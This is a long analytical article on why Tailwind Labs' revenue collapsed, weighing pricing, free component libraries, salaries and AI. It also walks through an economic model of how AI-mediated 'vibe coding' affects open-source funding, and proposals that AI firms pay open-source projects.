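Dries Buytaert created Drupal, a free system for building and managing websites, and founded Acquia, which hosts Drupal sites and sells related services. Within days of the layoffs, he published *AI is a business model stress test* on his site, dri.es. He wrote that AI had "stress tested" Tailwind's business rather than killed it, and that the business model had failed the test.

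Buytaert argued that work is hard to charge for if someone can describe it completely, because an AI tool can then produce it for almost nothing. His examples were documentation, ready-made page components, CSS libraries and open-source plugins. Tailwind Plus fits this description well. A developer can ask for one of its components, such as a pricing table, in a sentence, and the component is finished once it looks right and works.

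AI cannot so easily replace work that continues after the code is written, such as releasing new versions, undoing bad ones and watching for faults. "You can't prompt 99.95% uptime on Black Friday," Buytaert wrote. That standard allows a website about 43 seconds offline a day, and an online shop will pay somebody every month to meet it. He said this is why Vercel can give away the web framework Next.js and make its money from hosting. Acquia does much the same with Drupal.

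Buytaert said openly that Acquia was his own company. His argument favours its business, which doesn't make it wrong, but Tailwind is only partly comparable to Drupal. Drupal runs on a server for as long as the website exists, so its users always need hosting. Tailwind CSS runs while a developer is building a site and produces an ordinary stylesheet that any host can serve. Tailwind Labs therefore had nothing of its own to operate, and following Acquia's example would have meant starting a hosting business to compete with companies like Vercel. Buytaert conceded that CSS frameworks were "a harder case" and that some open-source projects make "great features, but not great businesses".

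When amarsahinovic (2026) posted the essay to Hacker News, several people doubted that operations were any safer from AI. Roark66 said he had been running systems by prompting AI since the tools came out, and that 99.95% uptime was achievable for someone who knew how to correct the mistakes. For example, he said, a model asked to set up an application with a database may copy the database password instead of linking to the original, so the application stops working when somebody changes the password. sanderjd replied that this was exactly what Buytaert had meant: AI can help an expert keep a site running, but nobody can get uptime just by asking for it.

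PeterStuer objected that AI could push down the prices of hosting companies like Acquia even if it never ran a site unaided. He thought that companies buy hosting mainly to hand a problem to someone else, and that managers will always like doing so. But if AI lets a company's own staff run its systems more cheaply, managers will find the outside contract harder to justify.

Another user, vedmakk, wanted to add "a big fat 'YET!'" to everything Buytaert said AI could not do, though Buytaert's subtitle already included "yet". The errors Roark66 described in January may already be less common, so Buytaert's distinction is more useful for predicting which businesses AI will hurt first than which ones it won't hurt.

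Buytaert was blunter in May. In CMSWire's *Drupal's Dries Buytaert* (2026), a podcast interview, he praised Tailwind's product and people but said it had "just a bad business model". He also described Tailwind Plus as a subscription, though it was a one-time purchase. Many other critics thought selling it that way was the real mistake.

### One payment for life

Joost de Valk, who founded the search-optimisation company Yoast, had bought Tailwind licences for several of his companies. He agreed with Buytaert about AI, but wrote in *The Tailwind paradox* on joost.blog that the pricing was "a ticking time bomb regardless of AI". A company that sells lifetime access charges each customer once but owes them updates forever. Only a limited number of developers use Tailwind and are willing to pay $299 for components, and each sale reduces the number of potential buyers left.

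In kevlened's Hacker News thread, Aurornis compared the company to a gym that sells cheap lifetime memberships. The gym does very well until everyone in town who wants a membership has one, then still has to pay rent and staff.

De Valk also guessed that the founders, having made millions early on, had decided they had enough and were too decent to charge developers every month. Wathan, however, said he had chosen lifetime pricing to earn as much as possible while Tailwind was popular.

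He had some evidence for that choice. Tailwind UI originally sold its components in separate packages. According to the show notes for an episode of Hackers Incorporated, a podcast Wathan hosted with the software founder Ben Orenstein, the company replaced the packages with a single lifetime purchase "last summer" and the business had since doubled. A Hacker News user dated the episode to 2023, which would put the change in summer 2022. One segment covered what happens "when you run out of new customers", so Wathan had discussed the main objection to lifetime pricing well before the layoffs.

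The same episode covered Build UI, a programming course whose makers had switched to lifetime pricing on Wathan's advice. The show notes called the result an "instant success". In January 2026 the Hacker News user tshaddox, who had bought the course and liked it, wrote that it had been "completely dead for at least a full year". Another user replied that it would still be selling if its makers had kept adding material. Lifetime pricing may have contributed to the decline, since existing customers would not have paid for new lessons. Neither user knew why the updates had stopped.

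### Walling's case for an annual fee

Walling had run businesses based on one-time sales and lost 90% of his revenue from one month to the next during the 2008 financial crisis. On Startups for the Rest of Us, he suggested that Tailwind Labs could have charged $399 a year, with customers who stopped paying keeping what they had but receiving no more updates. He agreed with Wathan that a monthly plan would have been a disaster. With an annual plan, he thought, the company would have made less in the boom years, but its revenue would have levelled off instead of collapsing.

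Wathan accepted that an annual plan "could have maybe worked", but he still thought many subscribers would have downloaded everything and cancelled. He expected a subscription would have discouraged buyers and earned less in total, and that subscribers would have left anyway once AI could build their pages.

The hypothetical example in the table shows how much these points matter. It uses Walling's $399 rather than the $299 that Tailwind Labs charged for a personal licence. Neither man gave a renewal rate, so the two rates shown, 40% and 80%, are only illustrations. Both cases assume 1,000 new customers a year for three years and 200 in the fourth.

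| Hypothetical result | One payment of $399 | $399 a year, 40% renew | $399 a year, 80% renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paid per customer over five years | $399 | $658 | $1,341 |
| Customers needed to match 1,000 one-time sales | 1,000 | About 610 | About 300 |
| Revenue in year three | $399,000 | $622,440 | $973,560 |
| Revenue in year four | $79,800 | $328,776 | $858,648 |
| Fall from year three to year four | 80% | 47% | 12% |

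Over five years, the average subscriber pays $399 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴), where r is the share of subscribers who renew each year. Since the first payment is the same under both plans, a subscriber pays at least as much as a one-time buyer. The annual plan earns less over five years only if it deters more than about 39% of buyers at the lower renewal rate, or 70% at the higher one.

Wathan did not say how many buyers he thought a subscription would have put off. The doubling after 2022 doesn't show how many either, because the company had switched from one kind of one-time purchase to another and had not tried a subscription.

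To account for his point about cancellations, suppose 80% of subscribers normally renew, but only 40% do in the fourth year because they have started using AI. Revenue then falls by 52%, to about $469,000. That would be a serious loss, but smaller than the 80% fall under one-time pricing, and the company would have more time to respond.

But the company probably could not have achieved the higher renewal rate with individual developers. Under Walling's plan, customers would have renewed only for updates, so the company would have had to keep producing components worth another $399 when it was already short of time for its commercial products. Wathan had reason to doubt that individuals would keep paying, even if Walling was right that subscription revenue falls more slowly.

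### Selling to companies

Wathan conceded more about business customers. He said that Tailwind Labs could probably have sold team licences by subscription from the start, and that this might have made "a pretty substantial difference". He said businesses object less to annual fees, which are also easier to justify for them because employees come and go and somebody has to manage their access.

Walling also wanted Tailwind Labs to sell bigger contracts. Through TinySeed, the start-up investment firm he co-founded, he knew of a few companies that sold components to developers. Some charged individuals $200 to $400 but made much of their money from packages at $5,000 or $10,000 a year, which included more support. If a customer's purchasing department had to approve the deal, he would charge at least $35,000. One customer paying $5,000 a year would have brought in as much each year as five one-time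 sales of Tailwind Labs' $979 team licence.

Wathan, who agreed that he should probably have pursued such deals sooner, joked that the contracts "collect dust in some folder" for years.

The Hacker News user ttcbj, who runs a small software business, thought it was not too late for Tailwind to change its business model. His company had switched from one-time sales to recurring fees about 20 years earlier. He had expected a disaster but got only one angry call, and that customer stayed. Recurring fees had brought in about 70% of the company's revenue since then.

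Tailwind Labs had less freedom to do this because it had promised lifetime access. It could have charged new customers a subscription, but it needed a separate product to get more money from existing ones. Wathan told Walling that its next product, ui.sh, would be a subscription.

Someone else on Hacker News pointed out that MUI, a rival component company, already sold subscriptions. c-hendricks replied that MUI's customers paid for support and extra features, whereas Tailwind Plus looked to him like a set of basic parts such as buttons and sidebars. He noted that it had nothing like MUI's data grid, a complex table component included in MUI's free version. If he was right, Tailwind Labs would have needed to change its product as well as its price.

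### A full market and free components

The argument about running out of buyers depends on how many were left. In a 2025 survey of CSS users that Nichols cites, 51% of respondents used Tailwind CSS. Developers who did not use it had probably heard of it and chosen something else, so they were harder to win over than those discovering it in 2021 or 2022.

Installations still kept rising. joost.blog put them at 75 million a month in January 2026, and Tailwind Labs put them at more than 110 million a week in September. If the two counts are comparable, installations grew about sixfold in eight months. Few of these installations can represent new buyers. Automated systems may reinstall the package each time they build a site, and AI app builders add it for people who have never heard of Tailwind. The market for Tailwind Plus could therefore have been saturated even as use of the framework grew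 rapidly.

However, a saturated market should not have reduced sales to nothing. People still learn web development every year and new companies still hire them, so sales should have settled at some lower level, and Wathan kept thinking they had. Since sales declined for three years, something else was probably also reducing them, although even without it they might have settled at a level too low to pay eight people.

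Free components are an obvious possible cause of the drop in sales. shadcn/ui, first released in 2023, is a collection of components built with Tailwind CSS that developers copy into their own projects, much as they would with Tailwind Plus. Bhandari's *Developers killed Tailwind. Not AI* blames developers who refuse to pay for what they can get free. This can't be the whole explanation, because free code was also easy to find when Tailwind UI was selling well. Bhandari himself says junior developers had copied code from the website CodePen for years. The free alternatives must have become better or easier to use.

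The blogger offbeatengineer more persuasively connected the free components with AI. People bought Tailwind Plus to save time, get a consistent design and see how good components were built. AI tools could now provide all three on request, and shadcn/ui had become the standard for the component code they wrote. Its creator works at Vercel, so the components don't have to earn money. When a developer asks an assistant for a sign-up form and gets one built from shadcn/ui, it makes little sense to blame Tailwind Labs' lost sale on AI alone or the free library alone.

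Some customers thought Tailwind Plus had fallen behind for reasons other than AI. gterez, an early buyer who called it one of his best purchases, wrote in kevlened's thread that the company had concentrated on React, which he did not use for most of his work, and had still not produced a complete component library when others had. He said he would have struggled to recommend it to a new user "even before factoring AI in". Aurornis had seen companies decide against it when their designers first drew pages in Figma, a design program, because the designers did not want to use somebody else's components if they had to redraw them.

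### One route to customers

Tailwind Labs relied on its documentation to introduce people to Tailwind Plus, and critics asked why it had so few other ways to reach them. In LeadDev's *What Tailwind teaches us about open source in the age of AI* (2026), Jono Bacon, who runs a consultancy for developer communities, recommended Reddit, YouTube and events. He said material published there can also make AI assistants more likely to mention a product. The article also suggested webinars and a traditional sales team.

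burningChrome, a Hacker News user who does search marketing on the side for four clients, reported that they had lost up to 40% of their traffic, about as much as Tailwind's documentation had, and that short video advertisements seemed to be making up for the loss. But each video needed a script, filming and editing, and Tailwind Labs had no marketing staff to do that work. Jeffrey Paul of the digital agency Fueled said in LeadDev's article that many important open-source projects have neither the time nor the resources for marketing.

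The company also made little use of its email newsletter. freedomben, the customer who had defended Wathan, recommended it in the Hacker News thread, but several readers could not find where to sign up. LouisLazaris, who said he was "knee-deep in the tech newsletter niche", had never seen an official Tailwind newsletter. Someone suggested looking on Tailwind's blog, where the latest post was more than five months old.

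More marketing could have brought in visitors without making them more likely to buy, since visitors from YouTube would have had the same free alternatives as everyone else. A sales team selling support contracts to large companies might have done better, because those customers would have been paying for access to Tailwind's engineers as well as for components.

### The salaries

Chris Ferdinandi, the web developer behind the blog Go Make Things, contrasted the engineers' $275,000 salaries with the pay of CSS specialists, who he said struggled to find work that covered rent and food. He argued that companies had stopped hiring these specialists because they had decided back-end developers could style pages with Tailwind. He found it "less tragic and more poetic" that a new technology was now doing the same to Wathan's work.

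He gave no figures for the pay of CSS specialists, and Tailwind is only one of many things that could have reduced demand for them. Criticism of the salaries is fairer, since the company chose them. Wathan told Walling that he took pride in paying people more than they would probably get elsewhere. He said everyone at the company had received several raises without anyone ever asking for one.

Lower pay would have delayed the layoffs only briefly. If the four engineers had each earned $150,000 instead of $275,000, the company would have spent about $42,000 less each month. Monthly revenue was falling fast enough to offset that saving in less than three months. Wathan's forecast of six or seven months would have become nine or ten.

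The company could have built up a larger reserve over several years by paying staff less from the start, but only if the founders had left the savings in the business. They had been taking profits out, and Wathan told Walling that by then he felt as if he had already "gotten an exit" from the company. The pay policy gave staff some of the income from the good years, but it also left the company with high fixed costs when sales fell.

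### Bad business or bad timing?

Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, gave LeadDev two possible explanations for the layoffs. One was that Tailwind Labs "didn't have a good enough business, otherwise it would have succeeded". The other was that it had unlucky timing and was too small to put in place the processes and resources that bigger companies could use to cope.

The first reading is nearly circular, because its proof that the business was bad is that it failed. It is also hard to square with the years when the business paid eight people well and made its founders rich. Brock's second reading fits those years better, but it leaves out the choices that made the company vulnerable. A company of the same size with annual contracts would have had more time to adapt.

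In the same article, Tom Wilkie, chief technology officer of Grafana Labs, said he thought Tailwind was using AI as an excuse for not having built a successful business. He pointed out that open-source companies often failed before AI arrived. Grafana Labs gives away software for monitoring computer systems and sells a fuller version as a cloud service. Fewer than 1% of its 25 million users pay, so a company can evidently survive while almost all its users pay nothing. Tailwind Labs also depended on a small share of users who paid, but most of those users paid only once.

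Like Buytaert, Wilkie was defending the kind of business he works for. The investor Konstantin Vinogradov told LeadDev that this kind of business might not stay safe either, because AI agents could eventually build products on top of the free software themselves.

### How much of it was AI?

In the January comment that Willison reproduced, Wathan blamed AI for the layoffs without qualification. He later told Tighten that the story had been "spun" as "people lost their jobs because of AI", and that he was not sure it was "quite as black and white". He told Walling that AI was a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it. His later accounts are more useful because they allow for other causes, but the version he called spun was close to what he had first written.

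Hacker News commenters were divided along the same lines. ericmcer wrote that Tailwind was one of the few cases where he fully believed a chief executive who blamed AI for job cuts. dpedu thought that Wathan had failed to build a sustainable business and was shifting the blame.

The timing of the revenue decline does not establish its cause. Revenue peaked at the beginning of 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, but shadcn/ui also appeared that year and the rush of developers switching to Tailwind was ending. The peak also came about six months after the company introduced the single lifetime purchase. Some customers may have bought everything at once instead of one package at a time, which would have reduced later sales. If revenue doubled only temporarily after the price change, a return to its earlier level would have cut it by half, but the show notes do not say what doubled or for how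 long.

AI tools were also much weaker when the decline began. Wathan told Tighten that about a year and a half before their interview, he had asked on Twitter for a tool that could repeat a change from a few files across the rest of a project, and nobody could name one. ChatGPT could already answer questions about Tailwind and write simple components in 2023, so it may have taken some visits and sales from the start. But coding agents that build whole pages cannot explain the first year of falling revenue. The end of the boom and the new free components probably mattered more than AI at first, while AI probably mattered more in 2025.

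If so, one might expect the decline to have sped up as the agents improved, but Wathan described it as steady. However, he has not published the revenue graph, and a later cause could have grown while an earlier one faded, keeping the decline steady.

Two other facts suggest that AI was a major cause. Walling said the few component companies he knew through TinySeed were being hit hard by AI too, although their products and prices differed from Tailwind's. Tailwind's documentation also lost traffic while use of the framework grew. Experienced users look things up less often, which might explain part of the fall, but AI assistants are a more plausible explanation for so large a gap.

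The Hacker News user zdragnar proposed testing AI's effect by looking at the share of visitors who buy. If that share stays constant while traffic falls, he argued, AI is part of the cause. If it rises, the lost visitors may never have been likely to buy, and AI may have done little harm. The test was meant for websites in general and does not account for a fall in the share of Tailwind's visitors who buy. AI or free libraries could have caused such a fall by making Tailwind's components unnecessary.

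Separating the causes would take more detailed records.

| Possible cause | What it would have reduced | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A full market | The number of developers new to Tailwind | First-time human visitors to the documentation each month, and how many already owned a licence |
| AI answering questions | The share of new users who saw Tailwind Plus | Surveys of new users on whether they had heard of it, and visits by source |
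| AI writing components | The share of those people who bought it | Surveys of people who looked but did not buy, asking what they used instead |
| Free component libraries | The same share | The same surveys, with separate answers for people who chose a library themselves and those whose assistant chose it |
| The 2022 price change | Later sales to customers who had bought everything at once | Monthly sales before and after the change, split between new and existing customers |

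AI crawlers also visit websites, so their visits would first have to be removed from the visitor counts. burningChrome had noticed a surge of what looked like bots in his clients' statistics. If Tailwind's figures included many such visits, the number of human readers fell by more than 40%.

Tailwind Labs should have the sales records and some of the visitor data, but it has not published them. It can no longer test price or demand, because it closed Tailwind Plus to new customers in September 2026.

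## An economic model of AI use and open-source funding

In January 2026 four economists published a model of what might happen to open-source software in general if AI agents came between developers and their users. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés et al., 2026) uses Tailwind as an example and cites Wathan's GitHub comment. The economists use "vibe coding" to mean that an AI agent picks and assembles the open-source packages, often without the user reading documentation or reporting bugs.

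Their main result is that if maintainers earn money only from people who deal with a project directly, widespread vibe coding leaves fewer developers, fewer packages and worse-off users, even though AI makes everyone more productive. Neither the paper's title nor 404 Media's headline, *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, includes this condition. The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, later issued the paper in its own series with the same abstract, which includes the condition.

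### Downloads up, questions down

Koren and colleagues report that downloads of Tailwind CSS kept rising while developers asked fewer questions about it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They take this as a sign that people were using the framework more but engaging with it less.

They also rely on an earlier study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, who found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months of its release. That study compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. The comparison makes it unlikely that the drop happened because programmers had lost interest in forums.

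Questions on Stack Overflow have since almost disappeared. Sam Learner reports in *Someone Else's Code*, an article in the FT Weekend Magazine of 11 July 2026, that the site received more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT came out and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026. This makes the Tailwind figures harder to interpret, because such a large drop means fewer questions about almost every programming tool, including tools whose makers have nothing to sell.

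Downloads are also an imperfect measure of how many people chose a package, because automated installations count too. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of toolkits for building AI agents, gives an extreme example. Anthropic's toolkit had 103.8 million downloads a month but 3,300 GitHub stars, whereas MetaGPT had 42,000 downloads and 67,500 stars.

Koren's team has also run experiments, not included in the January version of the paper, with six AI coding models. According to Learner, packages that the models often recommended gained many more downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The experiments are better evidence than the Tailwind comparison because they connect downloads and engagement to what AI models recommend. Learner does not say how large the increases were or how the researchers measured engagement.

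### How the model works

The model starts with a developer deciding whether to write a new package. Writing it has an up-front cost, and the developer learns how good the package is only after finishing it. Most packages are ordinary and a few are excellent. With the paper's values, one in eight is at least twice as good as the worst, and one in a thousand is at least ten times as good.

The developer then decides whether to share the package. Sharing has its own fixed cost, and the developer earns a reward per user, π, which can be money from sales or donations, a better reputation, or a job offer. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the package attracts enough users, and better packages attract more.

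Users first choose a package. They then use it either directly, which may lead them to the developer's website and paid products, or through an AI assistant. The share who use it through an assistant is v.

New developers keep entering as long as they expect to earn more than they spend. Each shared package takes users from the others, so expected earnings fall until they only just cover costs. Existing packages also make new ones cheaper to write, so more packages bring in more developers, who write more packages. The process can also run in reverse, with fewer packages leading fewer developers to enter.

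| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | Share of use that goes through AI | 0.7 | Chosen as an illustration |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct and AI use | 3 | Experiments with AI coding assistants |
| β | Weight of existing software, as opposed to human work, in writing new software | 1/3 | Studies of production at technology firms |
| γ | How rare high-quality packages are | 3 | The distribution of GitHub stars |
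| σ | How readily users switch between packages | 1.5 | A study of video games |

### Lower costs and lower rewards

AI makes existing packages easier to use, including for developers who build new software on top of them. Koren and colleagues call this gain in usefulness u. If 70% of use goes through AI, then

u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ) = 0.3^(−1/3) ≈ 1.49

so each package is about one and a half times as useful as before. The cost of writing new software falls by much less, because existing software has a weight of only one third and the rest is human work:

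u^(−β) = 1.49^(−1/3) ≈ 0.88

That is a saving of about 12%. Meanwhile, if a developer earns nothing from people who leave everything to an assistant, the reward per user is

π = π₀(1 − v) = 0.3π₀

where π₀ is the reward before AI. A developer saves about 12% of the cost and loses 70% of the reward.

Koren and colleagues expect the savings from AI to come first, while most users still deal with projects directly. In their model, the number of developers rises by about 16% during that period and packages get slightly better. Once users have also switched to AI, there are 74% fewer developers and 70% fewer shared packages than at the start.

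Average quality falls by only about 5%. Lower rewards discourage developers from sharing weak packages, but weak packages also face less competition, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Users end up about 36% worse off, mainly because they have far fewer packages to choose from.

### Where the 84% comes from

The economists also worked out how far the reward per user could fall without reducing the number of developers. In their model, the number stays the same when

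(π/π₀)^(1 + β/σ − β/γ) × u^β = 1

The u^β part is the benefit of lower costs. The exponent on the reward comes to about 1.11, slightly more than 1, because a lower reward also leaves developers with fewer shared packages to build on. Solving for the reward gives

π/π₀ = (1 − v)^ω, where ω = (1/θ) ÷ (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With the paper's values, ω is 0.333 ÷ (3 + 0.667 − 0.333), or 0.1, and 0.3^0.1 is about 0.887, so the reward per user can fall by about 11%.

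Suppose a project has 100 users who each used to bring in $1, and 70 of them now use it through AI. To keep attracting developers, a project like this now has to earn about $88.66. The 30 direct users still bring in $30, so the other 70 must bring in $58.66, with each bringing in about 84% as much as a direct user.

Alternatively, AI users could bring in nothing if enough of the original $100 came from grants, company contracts or other sources that do not depend on how people use the software. If $84 came from such sources, the other $16 would shrink to about $5, leaving the project with roughly $89. Both requirements are 84% because either way the project must keep 84% of the $70 it would otherwise lose. The second requirement is a share of income before AI, and the same $84 would be about 95% of the project's income afterwards.

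### What the 84% would preserve

Another possible goal, besides keeping the same number of developers, is keeping all the shared packages. In the model, the number of shared packages falls in proportion to the reward, so this would require AI users to bring in as much as direct users.

On the paper's assumptions, keeping users as well off as before AI would take much less than 84%, because AI makes the remaining packages more useful. In the paper's formula for the benefit to users, they break even when π/π₀ is (1 − v)^(σ/θ), or about 0.55. AI users would then need to bring in only about 35% of what direct users do.

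The next table shows both figures for other values, with v kept at 0.7. Where σ changes, γ stays at twice σ, the ratio Koren and colleagues found in the GitHub data.

| What changes | AI users' contribution needed to keep the number of developers | Contribution needed to keep users as well off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 35% |
| Packages are harder to swap for one another (σ = 1.1) | 84% | 49% |
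| Packages are easier to swap for one another (σ = 2) | 83% | 21% |
| AI makes packages less useful than assumed (θ = 4) | 88% | 48% |
| AI makes packages more useful than assumed (θ = 2) | 76% | 15% |
| Existing software has twice the weight (β = 2/3) | 72% | 35% |
| AI also halves the cost of human work | 41% | 19% |

The value of σ looks like the weakest number in the paper. Koren and colleagues found no estimate for open-source packages, so they used one from research on how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. They think packages are harder to swap than games, which would make the true value lower. But σ has almost no effect on the 84%. It matters much more for users, who lose more from having fewer packages to choose from when packages are hard to replace.

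The cost of human labour matters far more. In the model, AI helps developers only by making existing packages easier to use, and the cost of their labour stays the same. The economists took θ from experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26% to 56%, but newer agents can do much larger jobs. In *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, Chad Whitacre (2026) gives the example of Steve Faulkner of Cloudflare, who rebuilt Next.js in a week.

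If AI cut the cost of human work by about five-sixths, the number of developers would hold steady despite the full 70% loss of reward. They would still share 70% fewer packages, because lowering the cost of building a package doesn't increase the reward for sharing it once it is finished.

A saving that large is more plausible for a first version than for the years of work that follow. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a free tool that moves data across the internet, told Learner that writing code the first time "was never the problem for any project" and that the hard part was maintaining it. In his experience, AI was much better at finding problems than at fixing them. The model has no separate cost for maintenance, which Tailwind Labs feared it could no longer afford.

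### How well the model fits Tailwind

Wathan's figures imply that each use of Tailwind led to only about a fifth as many documentation visits as at the peak. If AI accounts for all the missing visits, v is about 0.8 and the reward per user should have fallen by 80%. Use had roughly tripled, so total revenue should have fallen by about 40%.

Tailwind's revenue actually fell by about 80%, which means that revenue per unit of use dropped by roughly 93%. The model is too optimistic here because it includes AI assistants keeping users away from the developer's website, but not AI assistants producing a free substitute for what the developer sells. Both hurt Tailwind Plus, as did free component libraries and a market that was running out of new buyers.

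The January sponsorships are evidence against applying Koren and colleagues' worst case to Tailwind Labs. That case assumes that all income depends on direct use, but the company had sponsors before the layoffs and by March could cover its expenses from sponsorship alone. Some sponsors, such as Lovable, sell AI products that write Tailwind code, so use of Tailwind through AI was bringing in some money, though not in proportion to the amount of use.

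This shows that a well-known project can keep going after its sales collapse. It is weaker evidence against the model, which is about whether developers will start new projects. Wathan and his co-founders built the company when it could make them rich. A developer considering a similar project would see a company that had cut most of its engineers and relied on sponsorship that arrived after a widely reported crisis.

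### Open source that never depended on visitors

Several critics thought the model described an unusual way of funding open source. *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a post on a developer's blog, argues that most maintainers earn nothing and that the rest rely mainly on sponsors, support contracts or grants. It quotes a developer who could not think of any project that made money from "direct user participation". Tailwind Labs did make money this way, but the developer was right that few projects do.

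Koren and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by counting reputation and job opportunities as rewards. Learner himself credits the success of a free tool he released, which traces the path of water down rivers, with helping him get his job at the Financial Times. Koren told him that every developer wants their package to be popular, and asked why anyone who wants to be popular among humans should "write something that is only used by machines".

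The blog post concedes that maintainers are losing this kind of recognition. But nobody has shown that reputation falls in direct proportion to AI use, as the formula π = π₀(1 − v) assumes. An employer may still be impressed that millions of AI-built websites depend on a candidate's code, though a package hidden inside those websites may also be unknown.

The economists acknowledge that the model also leaves out companies that sell software or services to large businesses. Buytaert's Acquia and Wilkie's Grafana Labs earn their money this way and can charge customers whether people or AI tools read the documentation. Other maintainers are paid by an employer. Vercel, for example, has paid Rich Harris to work on his web framework Svelte since 2021.

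A 2024 survey that Koren and colleagues cite put organisations' contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time. The economists still think such funding falls well short of 84% of the total in many parts of open source. A project already backed by an employer or a foundation is in much less danger than their worst case suggests, while a small company selling templates to individual developers is in more danger.

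Whitacre agreed that Tailwind had "dramatically proved them right" about businesses that depend on attention, but he objected to the word "kills". He regards open source as a way for a community to develop software, and a company like Tailwind Labs as an outside subsidy for it. If one kind of subsidy fails, the community can look for another. Whitacre had an interest in finding new subsidies, since he helped create the Open Source Pledge, through which Sanity had paid Tailwind.

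His counterexample was OpenClaw, an AI agent that Peter Steinberger built largely by vibe coding. Within three months it was the 14th most popular project on GitHub, and Steinberger was moving it to a foundation instead of turning it into a business. OpenClaw shows that AI can help someone create a popular open-source project, but people choose OpenClaw by name and talk about it, while an AI agent can add Tailwind CSS to a website without the site's owner noticing. Koren and colleagues expected visible applications and hidden infrastructure to fare differently.

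### What researchers measured in 2026

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 12,108 saved conversations with AI coding assistants from 1,240 open-source projects. Projects tended to have more active contributors after their developers started using AI, and the work was less concentrated among a few people. The researchers found no general decline in code quality or in the share of proposed changes that maintainers accepted.

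These results are encouraging, but the heaviest AI use was in small, young projects with little collaboration, which are unlike Tailwind CSS. The developers had also published their AI conversations alongside their code, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. Koren and colleagues themselves predict an increase in activity before users switch to AI, so the increase doesn't show whether they or their critics are right.

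*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), however, reports that after AI adoption, the number of proposed changes rose and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. One-time contributors submitted more changes than before, but theirs were much less likely to be accepted. Each change still takes time to review. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, told Learner that he had stopped taking outside contributions altogether.

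Koren and colleagues treat the cost of sharing a package as fixed. If reviewing AI-written contributions doubled that cost, the number of packages developers share would halve under their formula, even if the reward per user stayed the same. Whitacre expected new filtering tools to reduce the problem fairly soon, but in July maintainers still described it to Learner as a serious burden.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* also contains a finding that its researchers had not expected. Users opened about 8% fewer issues (public bug reports and feature requests) than the researchers estimated they would have without AI, or roughly 431 fewer a week. This is consistent with Koren and colleagues' assumption that people who leave a package to an AI assistant stop dealing with its maintainers.

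The researchers think another explanation is that coding assistants first increased the number of proposed changes, while agents that can search code for bugs and report them are only now arriving. If so, the number of issues could rise again even if the human users who might have bought something don't return. Neither study measured maintainers' income, the part of the model that matters most to a company like Tailwind Labs.

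## Proposals that AI firms pay open-source projects, and what the firms have done

Koren and colleagues concluded that open source needs new ways to earn money from people who use it through AI. AI firms already charge those people for subscriptions, so several proposals made after the Tailwind layoffs would pay projects from that revenue. By early December 2026 the firms had made grants to foundations, given maintainers free subscriptions and agreed to buy two makers of open-source tools. There was no sign that any firm paid projects according to how much its assistants used them.

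### Do AI firms owe Tailwind anything?

Buytaert faulted Tailwind's business model, but in the same January essay on dri.es he raised "a fairness issue". He wrote that AI companies had trained their models on Tailwind's documentation and on everything the community wrote about it. Developers can now get Tailwind code and answers from those models without visiting Tailwind's site. He objected that the companies had taken something valuable without paying for it, and he thought the matter deserved a wider policy debate.

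PPC Land cites a developer who contrasted Lovable's reported $250 million in annual revenue with its apparent failure to pay Tailwind anything. One percent of that revenue would be $2.5 million, slightly more than all 70 of Tailwind's listed sponsors together would have paid in a year at January's prices. Lovable promised sponsorship soon after the developer's criticism.

Lovable could perhaps afford that amount, but how much it owes is harder to work out because its apps contain many other free packages. The models it uses also learned Tailwind partly from tutorials, answers and code by people outside Tailwind Labs, and a payment to the company would not reach them.

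The usual reply is that Tailwind Labs gave permission by choosing the MIT licence. Carlos Rolo, who manages open-source contributions at the data-storage company NetApp, told LeadDev that open code is "there for everyone to use" and asked what claims anyone could now make. LeadDev overstates the agreement among open-source experts when it reports a consensus that AI companies have no responsibility to fund open source. Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, had already suggested in January that AI companies should give part of their revenue.

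Rolo thought the responsibility lay with the companies that benefit from a framework. By that standard, some AI companies should pay regardless of what their models were trained on, because they benefit from Tailwind as ordinary users. Lovable puts it into every app it builds, and OpenAI built the ChatGPT interface with it.

The licence also covers only the framework's code, which is less than the reply suggests. The documentation apparently has no free licence, and tutorials and forum answers usually belong to whoever wrote them. In January, PPC Land described the law on training AI with such material as unsettled. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, but a company of five people can hardly afford a case like that.

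AI firms can also argue that they have helped Tailwind by spreading its use, although wider use no longer brought Wathan customers. Buytaert told CMSWire that the few people who reach a website from an AI tool are much better sales prospects than other visitors, but he did not know whether this made up for the visitors lost. Tailwind was earning far less per visit than it used to.

Wilkie of Grafana Labs told LeadDev that projects should stop asking AI companies to pay for their intellectual property and instead use AI to fix the things their users complain about.

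Koren and colleagues argue for payment as a way to get future software written and maintained. In their model, a developer collects only part of what a package is worth to its users, so developers start too few packages even without AI. The gap between a package's value and its developer's earnings widens when users switch to AI assistants, because the package becomes more useful to them and earns its developer less. This argument for payment would hold even if training on Tailwind's documentation had been fair.

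### Sharing revenue by use

The main proposals differ in where the money would come from and who would decide how to divide it.

| Proposal | Who pays | What sets the amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | AI platforms, out of subscriptions | How often their agents load each package | The maintainers of those packages |
| Paid crawling | Companies that run AI crawlers | The number of pages they fetch | The website's owner |
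| A stricter licence | Companies that want to avoid its terms | Negotiation | The copyright holder |
| A voluntary pledge | Any company that joins | Usually the number of developers it employs | Projects the company chooses |
| A pooled fund | Companies, governments and donors | Whatever each decides to give | Projects the fund's managers choose |

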